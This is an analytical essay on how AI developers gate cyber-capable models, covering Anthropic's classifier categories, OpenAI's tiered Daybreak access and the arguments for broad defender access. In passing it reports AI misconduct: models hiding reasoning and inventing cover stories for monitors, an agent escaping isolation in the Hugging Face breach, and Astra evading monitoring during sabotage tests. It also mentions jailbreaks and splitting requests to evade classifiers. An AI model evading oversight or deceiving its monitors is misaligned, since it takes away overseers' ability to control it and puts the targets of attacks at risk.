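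Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded to the break-in by calling instead for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company had just been attacked by a model that it could not use for its own defence.

By autumn, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest models internal for good. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which are far more powerful than the public ones. Some proposed reserving future frontier models for internal use, perhaps with outside access through products for business, science and mathematics. Others wanted the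 companies to stop training new models.

These employees were worried about the models' own behaviour as well as customers with jailbreaks. The sources told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or invented cover stories for the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model from the public would prevent strangers from misusing it, but wouldn't change how it behaved on the company's computers. Anthropic said in its reply, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed the main phase of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

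Accounts of the unreleased models come mostly from unnamed people, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problems are. If the accounts are accurate, people who want training to stop have a more consistent position than those who would keep the models internal. The argument for waiting is that running a capable model is dangerous before anyone has shown that its safeguards work. A developer that cannot reliably contain its model faces that danger as soon as it uses the model internally, and possibly during training.

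## The case for blocking tasks and checking users

Supporters of blocking tasks and checking users accept that the model keeps its hacking skill. They argue that these restrictions can reduce the danger enough while sacrificing far less than withholding everything would. Anthropic mostly restricts by request and OpenAI mostly by user, though each does some of both.

### Four categories of security work

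When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list divides security work into four categories by how much each task helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding from antivirus software; attacks on the internet's core infrastructure | Block everything |
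| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; building exploits; breaking out of a virtual machine; security tests of industrial, telecoms or payment systems; finding flaws that other models cannot easily find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; research on encryption protocols; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
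| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; fixing simple or known flaws; analysing logs; responding to break-ins; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; most blocks are false alarms |

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the tasks it prohibits have legitimate uses, since companies regularly try to evade antivirus software or copy data out of a network to test their own defences. It blocks these tasks anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

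The high-risk category is harder to handle because it covers much of the daily work of security professionals. In penetration testing, for example, a company hires someone to break into its systems and report how they did it. The tester follows much the same steps as a criminal, and only the company's permission makes the work legitimate. A classifier can't verify that permission from the request, so the rule is to refuse everyone. Anthropic expects to keep this block until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". Sorting by task can't separate legitimate testers from criminals, so the developer also has to know who is asking.

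The classifiers do not cover some wrongdoing that merely involves computers, such as cheating in games, scraping websites and ordinary online fraud. Other classifiers cover some of it, and Anthropic does not consider all of it harmful. Anthropic warned that the list could change as the company learned from real use.

### Flaws that other models cannot find

Anthropic lets Fable 5 look for some vulnerabilities, because defenders need to find them too. It wants the model to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can also find. It aims to block searches for flaws that those models cannot find, which it calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding," and searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

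Anthropic argues that an attacker gains little from Fable 5 if a rival's model would have found the same flaw, while a defender still gets the flaw fixed. It adds that security researchers and the US government have long believed that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches, so Fable 5's safeguards block it from generating exploits automatically, even where they allow it to search for flaws.

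This rule loosens as competitors improve. Once several other companies sell a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic has no reason under its own rule to keep Fable 5 from finding it. That prevents the restriction from outlasting its purpose, but it also means that less cautious developers partly decide what Fable 5 may do.

The rule hurts defenders who have only the public model. Their existing tools will miss a flaw that no other model can find, so the rule denies them help they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic offers that help through Mythos 5, but only to organisations it has selected. The rule is also hard to apply, because the classifier has to decide before anyone knows what a search will find. It presumably has to judge by how difficult the task looks.

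### What happens to a blocked request

Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on examples of forbidden cybersecurity exchanges and on attacks that its own automated systems generated, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The classifiers have a wide safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary reaches work that is probably harmless and would need a much better technique to reach exploit building.

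Anthropic says it accepted the extra false alarms so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available, which is the main trade-off in narrow gating.

Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes that trade-off easier to accept, because a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a capable model. An attacker gets the same model, which Axios reports lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The method depends on the weaker model being useful enough for ordinary work without being dangerous itself.

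OpenAI handled refusals differently with GPT-5.5, its main public model in the spring of 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a demonstration of a published flaw. The system may flag the chat and suggest rephrasing the request or joining OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. Or the model may refuse the dangerous part and offer a safer substitute, such as a tool that checks whether the user's software is affected. OpenAI's approach interrupts the work more than Anthropic's fallback does, but legitimate defenders also learn how to get fuller help.

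Fable 5's classifiers did not always follow the four categories. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tried the model soon after its launch in June. He told CSO, a security magazine, that it sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July list puts incident response and log analysis in the benign category, which the safeguards are meant to leave alone. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to the subject of cybersecurity without separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee was describing his first tests, which are limited evidence of how often this happened.

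A developer can narrow a margin once it understands its classifier's mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which the model's biology classifier blocked far fewer harmless requests than at launch. This may be harder in cybersecurity, where the classifier that Anthropic added to end the June order blocked more ordinary coding.

### Watching what users do

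Classifiers check each request as it arrives, so someone can hide an attack by splitting it into steps that each look innocent. Anthropic therefore also searches its 30-day records of Fable use for patterns of misuse. OpenAI has a similar need for records. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's most permissive security models might not be fully available to business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no record of their requests.

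Monitoring creates a risk for security teams because their requests can contain details of flaws they have not yet repaired, and anyone who stole the developer's records would learn where to attack. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis from a market research company, also warns that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". It connects the 30-day period with the White House's order on testing AI models. That connection is speculative, since the order concerns the government's access to models before release. But Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and foreign customers could reasonably want to know what those notices contain.

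### Differential access

Researchers had proposed giving defenders more than other users before either company did it on a large scale. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, called the idea differential access and described three approaches of increasing strictness:

- Promote access: make lower-risk capabilities widely available.
- Manage access: vary what different groups of users get.
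- Deny by default: withhold the riskiest capabilities from nearly everyone, with exceptions for selected defenders.

The choice depends on how dangerous the model's capabilities are and on the defenders' roles and skills. The institute argued that even under the strictest approach, developers should give defenders priority so they can prepare before attackers get similar tools. Under this scheme, Project Glasswing is close to denial by default, and OpenAI's programme began as managed access.

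### OpenAI's programme for verified defenders

OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that earlier restrictions had hindered legitimate work because defenders' requests can look like attackers'. Under the pilot, individuals who verified their identity faced fewer obstacles, and researchers who needed more access could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited everyone from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

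On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. It could, for example, examine finished programs for flaws and malware without their source code. OpenAI offered it only to customers in the highest tiers, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

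By May the programme had three levels of access to GPT-5.5, and in August OpenAI reorganised it under the name Daybreak. The table combines OpenAI's May rules with the August rules from its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Level | What OpenAI checks | What the level unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default (May) | No special check for security work | General work under the standard safeguards |
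| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access (May) | That the user is a legitimate defender | Code review, sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May) | Stronger verification, approved uses and secure logins | Authorised penetration testing and controlled tests of exploits |
| Daybreak Blue (August) | Identity, account security, approved uses and legal statements from the user, with monitoring | GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the system that screens security requests |
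| Daybreak Red (August) | The same kinds of checks, with separate approval for the level | Specialised models for advanced vulnerability research and exploit building |

In May, approved users at the middle level still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI illustrates the difference between the levels with the published flaw mentioned above. The default model refused to write a working demonstration. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote one, along with a deliberately vulnerable program to test it on. When the user asked to run the attack against a live system, only GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed.

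Anthropic and OpenAI differ on which tasks they restrict. Anthropic lists taking malware apart as benign work that any Fable 5 user should be able to do, while OpenAI names malware analysis among the tasks that Trusted Access makes easier. But OpenAI lets approved users do penetration testing, which Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block for every user of the public model.

### How much each level changes

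Defenders kept complaining that the leading models refused too much, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI then measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests in its public version and 2% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in Daybreak Red, completed 95%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

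Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the outer screening. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse such requests, and Blue leaves that training in place. The test did not cover everyday defensive work, where Blue may help much more. But for the most dangerous tasks, the restriction depends almost entirely on who gets access to Daybreak Red.

Red users can do things that would alarm most security teams if a stranger did them. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that bypasses a computer's protection of saved login data, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A penetration tester could have a good reason to want such a tool, but it could also be used to steal accounts.

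Users in the higher tiers get a model that refuses fewer requests, but it is not always more capable. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive and would not outperform it on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber received extra training in finding zero-days and building exploits, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder exploit test within the standard number of steps, and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

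These results support part of the argument for holding back the whole model. Much of the skill that OpenAI reserves for approved users is already in the model it sells to everyone, restricted by refusals and screening. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of the advanced requests in the other evaluation but built exploits in OpenAI's tests with Daybreak Blue access, so its refusals may depend a good deal on the setting and wording. A user who got past both the refusals and the screening could get dangerous help without a Daybreak Red account.

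### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI had to combine a delay with narrow gating for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In early August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on catastrophic risks. It postponed the release and strengthened its safeguards. On 3 September it released Astra and confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

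OpenAI nevertheless sold Astra to the public, but did not give every user the same access to its cyber abilities. The widely released version can do defensive work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Checks on users can therefore remove access as well as grant it. This could catch someone whose behaviour reveals harmful intent, but a wrongly flagged researcher would lose help with legitimate work.

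OpenAI monitors Astra for dangerous behaviour by the model itself whenever customers use it with tools, but this monitoring has become harder. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes did so while carrying out sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, but these test results matter for restrictions that rely on catching failures after release.

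On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and confirming exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, that OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small number of approved customers because attackers could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks. O’Shei (2026), a software developer and teacher, writes in the post *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that the customers are in Daybreak Red and include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

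### Selected partners and verified thousands

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has picked small groups for its strongest security models. When it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, it began with about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial, a security news site. About 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos through Project Glasswing by the time Fable 5 came out, according to SC Media. OpenAI's programme looks far more open, since the company spoke in April of thousands of people and hundreds of teams, but most of its verified defenders got existing models with fewer refusals.

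The companies differed more in how they treated individual researchers. OpenAI gave researchers who proved their identity more help than the public, even if they didn't work for a large company or a famous project. Anthropic's July rules for Fable 5 offered nothing comparable for high-risk work, and Mythos 5 went to selected organisations. Forrester reported at the June launch that broader trusted-access programmes would follow.

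OpenAI's approach is easier to justify if most defenders need only modest help, such as confirming a known flaw or testing a patch, because OpenAI can give many people that help while limiting exploit building to a few. Anthropic's smaller group of users is easier to monitor, and thieves have fewer accounts to target. But Anthropic's approach leaves more defenders with a public model whose classifiers sometimes block their work.

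### What an identity check can miss

Someone can pass every identity check and still intend to attack a system. A criminal may hold a real job at a security company, and an intelligence service can place an agent in one. Permission also applies only to particular systems, so a tester hired by a bank may attack that bank's systems and nobody else's. In OpenAI's example of the attack on a live system, the user names the target, but nothing in the request shows that the owner has agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access requires more confidence about who users are, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

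OpenAI responds by adding other protections to the identity check. Users have to accept limits on what they may do and make legal statements about their work, and OpenAI monitors their use. Investigators can trace a verified user who attacks someone, which should deter most people with a career to lose but will do much less to deter a foreign intelligence officer. GPT-6 Cyber is also trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets, but a dishonest researcher can lie about the scope. This training mainly protects against the model going further than an honest user wanted.

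Attackers can also gain access by stealing an honest person's account. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger account protection from 1 June for individuals who used its most permissive models, and hardware security keys from 1 September for all individual Daybreak accounts. A hardware key is a small device that the user must have to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. In May, organisations had the looser option of stating that their own login systems resisted phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their credentials. These measures make remote theft much harder, but they do not stop an employee from sharing access or running a request for someone else.

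Access through other companies adds another gap. OpenAI lets firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its security models into products and services for their own clients, as Axios reported. This brings the models to organisations that would never apply for an account, but it also puts another company between OpenAI and the person making the request. OpenAI warned in April that it may see less of who is using its models, in what setting and for what purpose when customers reach them through outside platforms. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors shows that even a small programme faces this risk.

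Identity checks also don't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model may pursue something its users did not ask for. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet. It also strongly encourages them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them, though in August it did not require this. OpenAI's own agents got past its isolation in the Hugging Face break-in, so a recommendation looks like weak protection for customers with fewer resources than OpenAI.

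### Defenders outside the programmes

O'Shei argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, but not the open-source projects they depend on. Independent maintainers are then "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools", as other people find flaws in their code faster than the maintainers can fix them. Katie Moussouris had made a similar complaint about Mythos 5. OpenAI's early identity checks did not require a large contract, so the criticism applies more to the top levels of access than to the programme as a whole.

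In September OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months, in the form of subsidised Daybreak access, training and support rather than cash. OpenAI's *Daybreak* invites local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register their interest. Registering does not guarantee access, but the offer reaches groups that Project Glasswing mostly left out.

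In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, maintainers do not need to search for flaws themselves. Experts check the models' findings, then develop and test patches for the maintainers to review. OpenAI reports 65 projects under review, 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (about 69%). That acceptance rate is a good sign that the help is useful. However, 65 projects are very few compared with the open-source software that companies use, and expert review is hard to expand quickly.

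Foreign defenders face a further obstacle if access depends on the US government. When officials first let Mythos 5 return in June, Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations and was still negotiating access for the wider group of partners at home and abroad. OpenAI has tried to reach some foreign defenders directly. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the company's subsidies as global, and in late September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. But an offer to a close American partner does not show that a hospital in a country on poor terms with Washington could get the same help.

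In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI defends early access for a limited group by pointing to what it calls a "defender's window", a limited time for defenders to strengthen their systems before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. If OpenAI is right, a smaller organisation that waits months for approval loses much of the benefit. O'Shei welcomes the head start for the same reason, but adds that everyone else will still have to withstand similar models once they spread.

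### Who decides who is a defender

Both programmes let private companies decide who may use some of the best defensive tools. European governments objected when Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners. OpenAI agreed with the principle a week later, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to decide access by clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, and to automate the process over time.

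That reply works reasonably well for the lower levels, where approval depends on whether applicants can prove their identity and OpenAI has little reason to favour one honest programmer over another. It is much less convincing for the strongest models. Identity checks alone would not reduce thousands of defenders to about 30 partners, so OpenAI must have chosen among legitimate people and organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers, confirms that users need separate approval for that level.

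OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in these choices, because they sell security tools of their own and may end up judging applications from competitors. A security firm that can build GPT-6 Cyber into its products has an advantage over one that cannot. An Axios headline called the two companies "cybersecurity's kingmakers". Even a developer acting in good faith will find it easier to trust large customers it already knows, and a newcomer rejected by both companies has no equally good supplier to turn to.

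Letting a government decide would replace the commercial conflict of interest with a political one. US officials already had this power over Mythos 5 in June. Their agencies know more than a company about foreign spies and can be better at spotting someone who falsely claims to be a defender. But they have less reason to care about a maintainer in Nairobi or São Paulo whose code runs on American servers.

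## The case for broad access

Advocates of broad access think that programmes for approved users exclude too many of the people who protect software, and that these programmes do little to stop attackers, who have other tools. Their best-known statement is a June 2026 open letter against the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Katie Moussouris, who signed it, and Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, have made related arguments in more detail.

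### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the letter in the two days after the order. It went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on Sunday 14 June. People kept signing, so press accounts give different totals. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported just over 40 signatories on Sunday evening, Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) about 100 on Monday afternoon, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) nearly 150 on Tuesday. When the list had 126 names, SC Media counted at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

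The signatories asked the government to lift the controls on both models and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They disagreed about whether AI should be regulated at all, but wanted the government to base any rules on scientific evaluations, consult industry and academia, and follow a democratic process. They also wanted enforcement to be fair and give developers time to fix problems, and restrictions to go no further than public safety requires.

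Security leaders who wanted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos-class models lifted called the models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* notes that they did not dispute that the models could write working exploits. They also put Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American ones. They objected that Amazon's researchers had obtained only a security review of code, which they did not consider an offensive capability and which several other models could provide.

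Many of the signatories sell security products or services. Stamos is chief product officer at Corridor, a startup that works on securing AI coding, according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 875 transcript*. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, attacked some of the signatories in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*. He found four people, including Moussouris, who had also contributed to an April paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By his account, that paper warned that AI-driven attacks were the new normal and that defenders could not keep up. He accused its backers of exaggerating the threat to sell services, then playing it down when the order hurt their market.

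The April paper and the letter are easier to reconcile than Ottenheimer allows, because someone can believe that AI has made attacks much more dangerous and still think that withdrawing one company's models is a poor response. But if Ottenheimer describes the April paper correctly, its contributors treated fast discovery of flaws as part of the danger. Two months later, four of them signed the letter, which presented fast discovery mainly as a help to defenders.

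### Why defenders need the models

An attacker may need only one serious flaw in a program, so defenders have to find and repair them all. Suppose a program has 100 such flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one that remains. If the defenders repair 50, the attacker has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the others. If they repair 90, that chance falls to about 10%. Defenders therefore gain a lot from a tool that can search all their code.

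However, the attacker may have the same tool. If it raises the chance of finding each remaining flaw from 1% to 5%, an attacker facing the last 10 flaws again has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. This example uses invented numbers and treats the attacker's finds as independent of the defenders'. In practice, two people using the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps whichever of them searches first. Advocates still have to show that broad access speeds up repairs more than it helps attackers.

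Supporters of broad access argue that finding and repairing flaws is mainly defensive work. In her June post for Luta Security, Moussouris says defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Her company helps organisations manage vulnerabilities, so it may gain business when models find more of them.

Fort argues in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that defenders often don't need to build exploits. He compares vulnerabilities to loose bricks in a castle wall. An attacker has to work out which bricks to pull, and in what order, to bring the wall down, but a defender can cement them back in without knowing the attacker's plan. Fort claims that AISLE's system matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws, but not at writing exploits.

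Defenders do most of this work, but it can also help attackers. Kahn points out that a model must find a vulnerability before fixing it, so an attacker could make the same request to learn where it is. Stamos acknowledged to Axios that a proof of concept can serve as a blueprint for attack code, though it also helps security teams understand what they have to protect.

The advocates' other main argument is that attackers don't depend on the restricted models. SANS, the training organisation, says sophisticated attackers had combined several models into capable systems long before Fable or Mythos existed, and that they "don't apply for export licenses". A restriction reliably takes the model away from companies, because they obey the law and their suppliers' terms, but criminals can use something else.

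This argument also weakens the advocates' complaint, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders can switch to them too. Zack Korman, cofounder of the security startup Embroidery, said that statements in the letter "contradict each other", according to SC Media. He added that lifting the order would still leave most defenders without Mythos. Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud, says in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that companies without Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities". AISLE's own business relies on widely available models. Most defenders therefore probably lost little bug-finding ability during a few weeks without Fable 5.

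In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos told Hendrix (2026) that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, although others had already overtaken human experts in 2025. A somewhat better search helps defenders, who have to check everything, more than attackers, who need only one way in. Defenders also want models for other work, such as detecting break-ins and automating their security teams' tasks, and Stamos thought Fable looked very promising for this. Few companies had time to build Fable into their systems, but he warned that suddenly withdrawing Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures around the world.

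He and others also feared that the order would affect models it did not cover. Security experts told Axios that developers might try to avoid similar treatment by removing abilities that defenders already relied on. This fear soon had some basis, as in late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. In July Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that every US model was under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards.

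Fort worries most about dependence on a single supplier. Three weeks before he published his post, he told officials at NATO headquarters that if their cyberdefences relied on one US company, a single government directive could take them away. In April he had already warned in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that treating Mythos as indispensable could "concentrate a critical defensive capability behind a single API", meaning one company's online service. AISLE sells a system that customers can run on their own computers, and it advertises with the line "Frontier models can vanish overnight" above Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026). Even so, the order did what he had warned about. He wants defenders to control their own tools, and wider access to Mythos would not give them that control.

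### What happened when defenders got access

The best evidence that defenders benefit comes from a restricted programme. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US technology firms that had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the firms without access, those with it more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. They disclosed about 150% more high-impact ones and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

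Other companies may have benefited too. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many as before in the Glasswing firms' code and more in other firms' code. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so the fall was in large part due to the increase in disclosures.

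Advocates can fairly cite this as evidence that a strong model helps defenders find more flaws without slowing repairs. It is much weaker evidence for giving the model to everyone, because attackers had no official access to Mythos Preview and the firms were large companies with staff to deal with what it found. Supporters of approved access can cite the same results, since the defenders benefited while the model stayed closed to the public. Mosk also concludes that the restricted release created a gap in software security between firms in different countries.

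### How much restriction the advocates accept

Opponents of the June order disagreed about what limits were acceptable. Some argued that nobody should restrict a model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Others argued that the government could restrict a model, including that ability, but only through a transparent process and if the evidence supported it.

| Who | Finding and repairing flaws | Other restrictions |
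|---|---|---|
| The open letter | Security code review is not an offensive capability | Acceptable only under a scientific, democratic and transparent process |
| Moussouris | Remove the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders | Some safeguards can stay |
| Stamos, for himself | No restriction | Written rules on the ability to build full, usable exploit chains |
| Fort | Defenders should have tools that no single provider can switch off | Accepts that governments may still regulate models |
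| Senator Mark Warner | No separate rule | Export limits may sometimes be justified, with clear rules and consistent standards |

Moussouris comes closest to the stronger claim. She writes that the danger lies in the bugs, not the models' capabilities, and she wants "broad defender access" as fast as possible. But she also says "Not all guardrails need to go", so she is not asking for a model that will help anyone attack anything. Fort gives arguments for the stronger claim but doesn't quite make it.

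Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepts the weaker claim. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that he criticised the order and asked Congress to set up a legal framework for testing and approving advanced models. As a group, the letter's signatories endorsed only the weaker claim, although some of them wanted more.

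Stamos combines the two. He would leave bug finding unrestricted because it has become cheap, and would apply written safety rules only to building full exploit chains. He sees even that restriction as temporary, because he expects open-weight Chinese models to be well past Mythos within a year.

His proposal is closer to Anthropic's July policy for Fable 5 than one might expect from the argument over the order. Both would stop the public model from building exploits but let it find many ordinary flaws. They differ mainly over Anthropic's block on high-uplift searches and its wide safety margin.

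Developers have since moved towards wider access for defenders, though not for everyone. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a letter asking AI developers to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers. The companies also wanted governments to help coordinate and fund cyberdefence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The AI developers among these companies would gain customers from wider access. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and another access programme into three tiers to reach more defenders, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

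### Slow repairs and unskilled attackers

One objection to broad access is that repairs lag behind discoveries. The security technologist Bruce Schneier warns in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that many systems cannot be patched and many others never are. He also writes that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. In the example of the 100 flaws, suppose the model raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 5%, but defenders still repair only 50. The attacker's chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw then rises from about 40% to 92%.

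Schneier accepts that the short term will be more dangerous, but expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and attackers can't use them once everyone has the repaired version. Schneier expects programmers eventually to use AI to find and fix flaws as a normal part of development. This is a good reason to give the models to people who write software, but it offers much less to a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates.

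Stamos agrees that defenders probably cannot "patch our way out of this". He also wants them to use AI to detect and respond to attacks faster, which could protect some systems that nobody can patch. The experts Todd cited in October still considered repair the bottleneck. The White House had launched a national clearinghouse in July to check reported flaws and decide which to repair first, but the title of Moussouris's post about it, "All that Glitters is Not Patched", suggests she was skeptical.

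A company with permission to use a strong model also has to be able to afford it. Stamos says that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, spent about a million dollars running Mythos over its code. Smaller companies could not do that, and many have more basic problems. According to figures from Verizon that Axios cites, only about a quarter of the incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved an exploited vulnerability. Controlling who can log in and installing updates promptly may protect these companies better than access to Mythos would.

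The other objection is that automation helps unskilled attackers more than skilled defenders, because it makes experts faster but lets beginners find flaws they couldn't find before. Stamos describes something like this among bug hunters in 2025, when he saw mediocre 22-year-olds suddenly making spectacular finds. In June he still thought a person needed to know at least a little about security.

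Finding a serious software vulnerability may no longer require expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how he found a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models and no coding experience. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin, a website add-on used by more than 40,000 sites. The owners of those sites are unlikely to read a plugin's code, even with AI. They depend on its developer to fix the flaw, and then have to install the update.

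Advocates can reply that withholding Mythos would not have stopped Otto, because he needed only free models. He also reported the flaw, and many other amateurs could do the same. Both points are fair, and finding a flaw is not the same as attacking a site. But an attack on a neglected plugin may need only one flaw, so a rule like Stamos', which targets full exploit chains, could miss some of the attacks that beginners are most likely to manage.

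## Whether vulnerability finding can be separated from ordinary programming

A narrow restriction works only if someone can distinguish searching for vulnerabilities from other programming. Katie Moussouris thinks this is impossible, and wrote for Luta Security in June that the behaviour in the Amazon report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the requests that produced it were ordinary requests to repair code. Anthropic's later classifier blocked the technique but also raised more false alarms during routine coding. Supporters of narrow gating can accept her point about finding and repairing flaws, but they reply that building exploits is different work, which an AI developer can block without hindering most programmers.

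### Why a repair gives the flaw away

Suppose a program sets aside room for 100 characters but never checks how many a user sends. A longer message would overwrite other data in the computer's memory. To fix this, a model has to detect that the check is missing and add a line that rejects anything over 100 characters. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was, even if the model's output never mentions security.

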